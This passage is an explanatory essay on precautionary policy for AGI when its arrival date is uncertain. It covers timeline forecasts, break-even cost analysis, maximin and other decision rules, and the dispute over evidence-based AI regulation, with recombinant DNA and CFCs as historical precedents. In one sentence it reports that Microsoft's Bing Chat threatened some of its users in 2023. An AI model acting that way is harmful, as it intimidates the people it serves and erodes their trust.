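# Precautionary policy for AGI when its arrival date is uncertain: planning from capability trends

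## The decision and why the date matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Several large companies are trying to build it. Nobody knows whether or when they will succeed, but governments and AI developers still have to decide how much to prepare.

The date matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a government needs five years to pass a law, hire inspectors and train them. If AGI arrives in two years, the inspectors will be ready three years too late. If it arrives in forty, the government will probably have trained them to inspect the wrong machines. Waiting for a firmer date also uses up time to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, suggests that governments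 plan for AGI the way defence ministries plan for wars. Planners pick plausible, serious futures and work out a response to each, without first agreeing how probable each one is. Such plans depend less on the date, but timing still matters. The study concedes that if the shortest credible forecasts (one to four years) are right, events may overtake much of the preparation it describes.

### What counts as AGI

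OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025) criticize this definition in *The Myth of AGI*, arguing that the term has no precise meaning, that its promoters define it to suit their financial interests, and that it does not refer to any technology now close at hand.

Good evidence supports their complaint about vagueness. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) asked people who have worked on AGI for years whether it had arrived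 and got opposite answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language models became general years ago, when they began doing things nobody had directly trained them to do. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI research when it was unfashionable, uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

Planning needs a definition of AGI that someone could check, at least roughly, and a definition based on work comes closer than most. Other researchers score models against ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. Sarma and colleagues cite scores on this test of 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5. Others define AGI as AI that matches the best human experts on virtually every cognitive task. The "most" in the work-based definition is vague, and a program might do most paid desk work without ever choosing its own goals, which is the trait behind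 many safety worries. A system well short of AGI could also be dangerous, for example if it were very good at breaking into computers.

Transformative AI differs from AGI in that it is defined by its effects, whatever the system's design. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A collection of narrow systems could transform an economy without any of them being AGI, and an AGI that its developer confined to a laboratory might have very little effect.

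### Capability, deployment and social change

"The arrival of AGI" can mean any of three events, which may be years apart. The first is when a capability initially exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when businesses and the public start using it routinely. The third is when its effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states.

A capability can exist before it is released, as happened that same September. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had produced it, so OpenAI already had a model more capable than Astra while outsiders were arguing over whether Astra, the released model, counted as AGI.

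Social change can lag much further behind. US factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the lags will be as long as before.

Some of the disagreement over dates disappears once the events being forecast are distinguished. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is the time employers would need to adopt the machines, and part is probably due to the wording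 of the questions, since phrasing alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years.

The event that matters depends on the policy. A thief can steal a dangerous model before anyone sells it, so security has to keep up with capability. Retraining schemes can follow deployment and job losses, which come later and give more warning.

### Timelines and capability trends

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and a proper one is a probability distribution over dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from spring 2026, uses a stricter definition than the one above: the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert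 gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Combining these figures, which is only approximate because they are medians of separate answers, gives about a one-in-five chance for each of five outcomes: by 2039, between 2039 and 2050, between 2050 and 2065, later this century, and not this century. A minister told only the median year would not learn how likely the earliest and latest outcomes are.

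A capability trend is the path of a measured ability over successive models. The best-known example tracks the "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To turn a trend in existing models into a timeline, a forecaster has to judge how the curve will continue and which point on it counts as the milestone. The second judgement is often the shakier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, but they admit that they do not know what time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. Earlier in the year, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had brought his median date for the milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because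 of new measurements of the trend. But he had also cut the time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one. If the time horizon grows exponentially and doubles every four months, his current estimate, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. If AI systems keep helping to build more capable successors that do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement, past rates of progress become a poor guide to future progress.

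Informed estimates of what comes next differ by decades. Based on METR's finding, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research has sped up but does not see this as evidence that AI will soon surpass experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. The spring panel's median of 2050 predates METR's report and might be earlier today. Different definitions explain only part of the spread. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

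### Two versions of the precautionary principle

Environmental law has dealt with this sort of uncertainty for decades. Its best-known tool is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The two most familiar versions require quite different things.

Governments adopted the weak form of the precautionary principle as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. They may still delay for other reasons. Under an AI version of the rule, a finance minister could not refuse to fund a testing laboratory merely because nobody has proved that AGI is coming,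 but could still refuse because the laboratory would cost more than it was worth.

The strong form comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", so the harm need not be serious or irreversible, and it sets no condition about cost. People should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The largest change is that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of ...". Under this rule, an AI developer would have to show that a new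 system is harmless before going ahead. Critics think this demand would stop useful technologies along with dangerous ones. The statement also says that the process must consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early precautionary controls usually cannot be well aimed. While a technology is young and easy to steer, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify steering it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells his main example. In 1908 people could have changed the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the harms are plain, but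 changing the car means changing the many other things that depend on it.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and no one can tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes may be. Croy concludes that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that finding out how much one can predict is practical work. People who measure capability trends are trying to do this work.

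The historical record is better than the strongest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of regulation, argues that industrial countries have controlled many technological risks fairly well, especially where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. In those cases, regulators could understand the harm without understanding the technology. Control has gone worse where capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, as AGI's seem to be.

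Amodei describes Anthropic facing this dilemma in 2023 and 2024, when it thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons but could not say what form the risk would take or how to test for it. Anthropic feared that early legislation would create paperwork and miss the danger, so it supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026 Amodei judged the risks clear enough for binding rules, and worried that the rules under discussion were already at least a year behind the technology.

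### Preparing, restricting and slowing

The available measures fall into three kinds, which act at different points and cost different things if AGI turns out to be far away.

Preparing means building knowledge, institutions and defences. Disclosure laws are one example. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* proposes that the European Commission order a high-level report on AGI preparedness, because AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. This kind of work can begin before AGI exists, and if AGI never comes, the loss is mostly money and attention.

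Restricting use means keeping a system, or some applications of it, away from some or all users. Amodei wants frontier models tested and audited as aircraft are, with the government able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. Such a rule governs release, but does not by itself prevent a developer from training a stronger model or using one internally. If the fear behind the rule was groundless, the public loses the benefit of the blocked product.

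Slowing development delays the capability itself. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers recent talks by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has called for a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and security are much better. Milder pacing proposals would slow progress without halting it. Slowing gives every other measure more time, but a mistaken slowdown postpones the benefits of every later model.

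Some policies belong to more than one kind. Amodei counts export controls on advanced chips among the steps that keep options open, but the controls also restrict who may buy the chips and slow down those who cannot get them.

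## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete

The simplest way to decide whether to prepare for AGI is to compare the cost of preparing with the loss it would prevent on average. Preparation is worth paying for if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the danger, L is the loss if it strikes, r is the share of that loss that the preparation averts, and C is the cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI disaster would cost $10 trillion, and that a government could build a laboratory for testing advanced AI systems for $2 billion. If the danger is real, the laboratory would avert 1 per cent of the loss on average, or $100 billion, perhaps because it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of catching the fatal flaw in time. It is then worth building if p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 2 per cent, the break-even probability. A minister only has to judge whether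 p is above or below 2 per cent, so someone who puts it at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent can both vote for the laboratory.

The probability of a disaster is lower than the probability of AGI. The expert panel of spring 2026 gave AGI, strictly defined, roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039. If the laboratory would be obsolete after 2039 and AGI has a one-in-ten chance of causing the disaster once it arrives, p is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, and the laboratory only just breaks even. A sceptic who gives AGI a 2 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 gets a p of 0.2 per cent and should turn the laboratory down at this price. An optimist who is sure that AGI will arrive by then, but gives it only a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing the disaster, gets a p of 1 per cent and should also turn it down.

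Public debate about AGI mostly concerns the probability p and the loss L, but a mistake about r, the share of the loss that a measure would avert, matters just as much. If the laboratory would avert only 0.1 per cent of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 20 per cent. Each additional measure also averts a smaller share, since a second laboratory would mostly catch flaws that the first had already caught.

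The formula gives poor guidance when L is enormous. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might put L at a quintillion dollars (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). The $2 billion laboratory then breaks even at a probability of one in five million, and a $1 trillion programme that averts the same 1 per cent breaks even at one in ten thousand. As long as p and r are above zero, a large enough L will justify any amount of spending. It will also justify spending the same amount against every other possible cause of extinction, which no government could afford. Someone who thinks AGI might prevent extinction from another cause could even use the formula to justify building AGI faster.

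A huge loss L also doesn't help in choosing between measures against the same disaster. L is the same for all of them, so it cancels out, and the best measure is the one that averts the largest share of the loss per dollar.

### When nobody knows the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a usable probability always exists. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) builds on a distinction that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each drew in 1921. Under risk, people can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes, as in roulette, whereas under uncertainty they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and thinks nobody has grounds for an answer.

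Break-even analysis works under some uncertainty. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it, even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. The method fails when the range is too wide. If the harm from a technology could be anything from nothing to human extinction, and the benefits anything from nothing to trillions of dollars, the comparison can come out either way.

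One traditional response is to treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. A person who lists "disaster" and "no disaster" gets a 50 per cent chance of disaster, but splitting "no disaster" into "stagnation" and "prosperity" lowers that chance to 33 per cent. Milton Friedman and other economists denied that uncertainty in this sense exists, arguing that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they are implicitly using. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, and that this does not mean the dogs know the odds.

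He concedes that total uncertainty is rare, and that a regulator can usually say, for instance, that a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 per cent likely. Whether that is enough depends on the decision. A range of 3 to 10 per cent is enough to justify the $2 billion laboratory, but a range of 1 to 5 per cent is not, because the break-even point lies inside it.

Leaving out risks that nobody can quantify would be worse. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) names runaway AI as a danger so unprecedented that its odds can't be reliably estimated, and warns that ignoring such dangers could seriously skew an analysis.

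### The trouble with strong precaution

The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, apparently without requiring any of these calculations. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a rule like this "leads in no direction at all", because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. The principle forbids building AGI because it threatens people's safety, but it also forbids a ban, because a ban could delay lifesaving medicines or let a less careful country build AGI first.

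Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than forgone gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and forget that regulation has side effects. A film-goer can picture a rogue AI much more easily than the patients who would die waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered.

However, some psychological biases lead people to take too little precaution, so psychology does not settle the matter against it. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, observes that people sometimes give too little weight to truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits. Preparing for AGI fits this description well.

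Martin Peterson's *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) makes a more formal objection, offering two proofs that precaution conflicts with basic requirements of rational choice. His first target is a rule that always prefers the act less likely to end in catastrophe and treats equally risky acts as equally good. Suppose two AGI projects each have a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, but if catastrophe is avoided, the first will probably cure several cancers and the second will probably produce nothing useful. The rule absurdly requires a government to be indifferent between them.

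His second proof concerns a weaker rule, which prefers the safer act only when the chance of catastrophe is not negligible and differs enough between the acts. This rule conflicts with the idea that better ordinary outcomes can ever make up for such a difference, so a government that followed it would have to refuse any benefit, however large, that came with a substantially higher chance of catastrophe. Governments that license nuclear reactors or research on dangerous viruses do not seem to reason this way.

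Thomas Boyer-Kassem objects that the second proof assumes a common scale for fatal and non-fatal outcomes, which a believer in precaution may deny. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem 2017), he stands by his objections after Peterson's replies. But Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that even without a common scale, a contradiction arises if someone accepts even one choice in which taking the substantially riskier option is permissible. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also finds it difficult to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The proofs don't rule out rejecting all such trade-offs, but few people would want to govern that way.

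Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. In a scheme that goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi, a decision-maker who cannot choose between several probability estimates first keeps only the options that are best on at least one of them, then picks among those using a second rule, which can be a cautious one. If credible estimates of p run from 0.5 to 10 per cent, building the laboratory is best on some of them and not building it is best on others, so both options remain and a cautious rule would select building. If every credible estimate is below 2 per cent, not building is best on all of them, so it is the only option left and the cautious rule has no effect. This seems a sensible role for precaution, though people can still disagree about which estimates are credible.

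### Planning on the worst case

Under maximin, the cautious rule that philosophers discuss most, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted form of it in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Sunstein repeats Gardiner's example, in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take B.

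Gardiner does not recommend maximin everywhere. He takes three conditions for it from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares little about the gains that playing safe would sacrifice.
- The alternatives to playing safe could end in an outcome that one can hardly accept.
- The threat is realistic.

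AGI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since the feared outcomes include human extinction.

AGI mostly meets the condition about probabilities, because there have been no previous AGIs from which to count disasters. Forecasters have more evidence for predicting the date, but their record is poor. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

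Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, reports that scholars of precaution seem to agree that a threat must be realistic to justify precaution, though they agree on little else. Sceptics such as Hanna and Bender would say that AGI doesn't meet this requirement, but that position has become harder to defend now that AI does so much of the work of building AI. Even so, a capable system need not be catastrophic, and the case that AGI could be catastrophic still rests more on argument than on observation.

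A $2 billion testing laboratory meets the condition about sacrificed gains, because that is a small sum for a rich country. A halt to AGI development does not meet it, given Sunstein's expectation that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner's rule therefore supports inexpensive preparation for AGI if the threat is realistic, but it supports a halt only for people who think they would lose little from one.

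Even the support for cheap preparation is a little shaky, because the philosopher of science Daniel Steel states Gardiner's conditions slightly differently. According to Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner also requires the precaution to guarantee that the catastrophe will not happen. No laboratory can guarantee that, and neither can a halt if somebody might cheat.

Critics also find the rule trivial. If a society can remove a threat of catastrophe for almost nothing, it obviously should, and nobody needed a principle to learn this. Steel adds that many decision rules agree in such easy cases, so the easy cases reveal nothing about which rule to follow when precaution is expensive. One rival is minimax regret, which measures how far each option could fall short of the best available one and chooses the option with the smallest possible shortfall. Some authors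 have proposed this rule as the meaning of precaution, and others have proposed maximin. The two can give opposite advice, as in this made-up case, where the figures are gains and losses in trillions of dollars:

| | AGI proves dangerous | AGI proves benign |
|---|---|---|
| Build it | −10 | +30 |
| Halt | −1 | −1 |

The worst result of building is −10 and the worst result of halting is −1, so maximin favours a halt. But halting falls short of the best choice by 31 if AGI proves benign, while building falls short by only 9 if AGI proves dangerous, so minimax regret favours building. If the worst result of building were −100 instead, building could fall short by 99, and both rules would favour a halt. Anyone who invokes precaution in a case like this therefore still has to estimate the stakes.

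*Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2005) proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. It suggests that regulators might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. Sunstein's 2024 essay adds that before following this rule, known as maximin, regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring benefits of $2 billion a year and at worst would lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which is a mistake if the country can easily absorb the loss. Another society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it pays to eliminate even one, it may have nothing left to address a lesser but still terrible hazard that has a 90 per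 cent chance of happening.

Within these limits, Sunstein is fairly tolerant of false alarms. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". If people then take too many precautions, "so be it". Excessive precautions are easier to accept for a laboratory than for a ban that delays medical progress by ten years. He admits that no simple rule covers the hardest cases, which require judgement.

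### Steel's tests

Steel thinks the precautionary principle can cover harder cases if people apply it consistently. He breaks each version of it into three adjustable parts: how much evidence of a threat is needed, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution to take. He also keeps the weak principle to rule out any version that lets scientific uncertainty delay action indefinitely. A government therefore could not adopt a rule of preparing for AGI only once its arrival date is known.

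The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel defines by two tests. The first, consistency, is that a version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it also recommends against. Take the version "if an activity might possibly cause a catastrophe, stop it". It recommends a worldwide halt to AGI development, because developing AGI might cause a catastrophe. But the halt might cause one too, for instance if countries went to war over enforcing it. This version therefore also recommends against the halt, so it cannot justify one.

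As Steel points out, ignoring threats for which the evidence falls below a fixed threshold, a common suggestion, does not solve the problem by itself. The side effects of the precaution may also pass the threshold, so both the threat and the precaution need checking each time. A stricter version requires some scientific evidence of catastrophe. Supporters of a halt would then have to show that such evidence exists for AGI but not for a halt. The testing laboratory would be easier to justify. It might conceivably cause harm, for example by leaking a dangerous technique its staff had discovered, but good evidence that this would be catastrophic is hard to imagine.

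The other test is efficiency. Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, a government should prefer the cheaper ones. For example, if a disclosure law costs less than a licensing system and would protect the public as well, the government should choose the disclosure law.

Steel's tests answer Sunstein's charge of paralysis better than Gardiner's conditions do, because they apply to expensive precautions as well as cheap ones. Their weakness is that the people applying them can adjust so much. A campaigner who wants a halt can look for a standard of evidence that the danger from AGI just meets and the danger from a halt just misses. But the campaigner must state that standard openly, so opponents can attack it.

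### The costs of preparing too little and too much

People who want governments to plan for early AGI often argue that under-preparing does more harm than over-preparing. Sarma and colleagues give both sides of this argument.

If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulation may be chaotic, and the United States may fall behind countries with more coherent plans. If it does not arrive until 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s seems to lose little, because it will only have hired technical staff and built the means to test and monitor AI systems somewhat early, and it can use both in the meantime.

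However, money and attention spent on a speculative danger are not available for present problems, and premature or badly designed rules can do lasting harm. Large companies can afford the cost of compliance, but start-ups may not be able to. Barriers to publishing open models may concentrate power in a few laboratories, and restrictions may hinder people who use AI for defence. The harm from over-preparing is easy to underrate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued, whereas failures to prepare are vivid and somebody gets the blame. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument from asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, as it does in the break-even formula when L is very large.

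The two sides are partly discussing different measures, so both can be right. The case for preparing early relies on laboratories and expert staff, while most of the case against it concerns rules that restrict what people may build or release. The laboratory costs about $2 billion, minus any benefit the country gets from it if AGI arrives late. The cost of a restriction includes the products and research it prevents, so C may be as uncertain as p.

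Sarma and colleagues favour actions that have value across many scenarios. For testing and monitoring dangerous capabilities, they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building the means of evaluation too soon. They do not apply this assumption to every policy. For example, governments can adjust help for displaced workers in response to observed job losses, although they need to build the system for delivering it beforehand.

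### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI models. He said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Some members of Congress had already written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Many others have made similar demands. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate it against.

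There are good reasons to wait for evidence before acting. A legislature that acts on a guess may regulate the wrong thing, and its rules may stay in force after the guess has been abandoned. People can invent any number of frightening scenarios, and requiring evidence is one of the few ways to decide which to take seriously.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence delays action on real dangers, and that industries have exploited this before. In 1965 a cancer doctor testified to the US Congress that it should take "no action" on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The paper prints both remarks beside one from the 2024 letter to Newsom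 and invites readers to guess which is which. It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped run the company's denial campaign, later broke with it, and concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison shows that people can make reasonable-sounding demands for evidence in bad faith, but not that today's demands are made that way. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who makes them as a single group. The tobacco companies were also casting doubt on studies of people who had already fallen ill, whereas nobody has yet been able to study an AGI disaster. And since tobacco and fossil fuels are both cases in which the danger turned out to be real, a fair test would also have to count false alarms.

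Their argument about why the evidence is incomplete is stronger, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch. A government that simply waits for evidence may therefore keep waiting even when there is plenty to find.

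The most convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk would be the catastrophe itself, as the AI publication Transformer notes in a commentary on the dispute. Transformer adds that if lawmakers start only after a dangerous capability appears, and then take another 24 months, their law may come too late. They therefore have to act on evidence of capabilities and near misses.

Casper and colleagues propose treating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, differently from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that manufacturers must print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They think it is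 a reason to adopt process regulation rather than postpone it, because such rules help reduce ignorance about the risks.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen goals for rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, commission independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. They could also protect employees who expose violations. By the paper's count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had fully adopted only one of the fifteen, a government institute for studying AI.

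Opponents worry that the paperwork will be burdensome and lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They add that if the information does lead to heavier regulation, it will be because lawmakers found it persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. They call the harm of wrongly including a few companies in a registration rule "practically negligible". That is plausible if the rule covers only developers who spend a great deal on a single model, but less so if it also covers small companies, as Sarma and colleagues' worry about start-ups suggests.

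A cheap measure still has to avert enough loss to justify its cost. A reporting rule that cost $20 million and averted 0.01 per cent of a $10 trillion loss would break even at a p of 2 per cent, the same as the $2 billion laboratory. The better argument for the rule is that the reports would help governments estimate p and r before they decide on anything more expensive.

The best-known statement of the evidence-based position is a 2024 essay by a group of academics led by Rishi Bommasani, which said that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised the essay sharply. They found its milestones too vague for anyone to know when policymakers had met them, and they complained that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. But the two positions are closer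 than this criticism suggests. Casper and colleagues noted that the essay also called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, all of which have close counterparts among their own fifteen goals. They objected that it gave regulators no particular role in bringing these about. An expanded group returned to the subject in the journal *Science* with *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which calls for policy that follows the evidence and also speeds up its production.

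Both groups want governments to start collecting evidence now, and both accept that weak evidence can be a reason to hold back on the most restrictive rules. They disagree about how much evidence those rules should require and how far to trust an industry that produces so much of it. Anthropic backed disclosure laws and then called for binding rules in 2026, which is roughly the sequence both groups recommend.

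## What precaution achieved and cost with earlier technologies

Governments acted late on the real dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels, but people acted early on some other technologies, whose dangers sometimes turned out to be slight. For each technology, the questions are what people knew when they acted, what they did, what happened, and what they gave up. What they knew matters because a reasonable precaution can still turn out to be unnecessary, as fire insurance does for a homeowner whose house never burns down.

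### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. Nobody knew, and Berg postponed the experiment even though no one had fallen ill and the worry was based entirely on reasoning about what such bacteria might do.

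In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to a rough guess at the risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments should still not be done. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on these ideas in June 1976.

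The feared epidemics never came, even after the NIH relaxed its safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards were not what had prevented them. The NIH had good grounds for relaxing them. In one set of experiments, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the bacteria far less dangerous than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its rules in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory care.

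Most of these experiments turned out not to be dangerous, but the precautions did little harm. The full pause lasted about seven months. Some research on tumour viruses waited several years longer, and universities built secure laboratories that they soon did not need. American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982, so any delay to the first medicines was probably short. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the episode as a mistake. Its defenders reply that biologists would have faced harsher restrictions from government if they had not policed themselves. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at its universities for several months. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, and it is impossible to know whether it would have passed one without Asilomar.

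The precautions agreed at Asilomar restrained people who already wanted to be careful. The resulting guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies mostly followed them voluntarily. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was starting a secret programme to engineer microbes for war.

### The ozone layer

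Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They seemed ideal because they are not poisonous and react with almost nothing. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out in *Nature* that this stability was a problem. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

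Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

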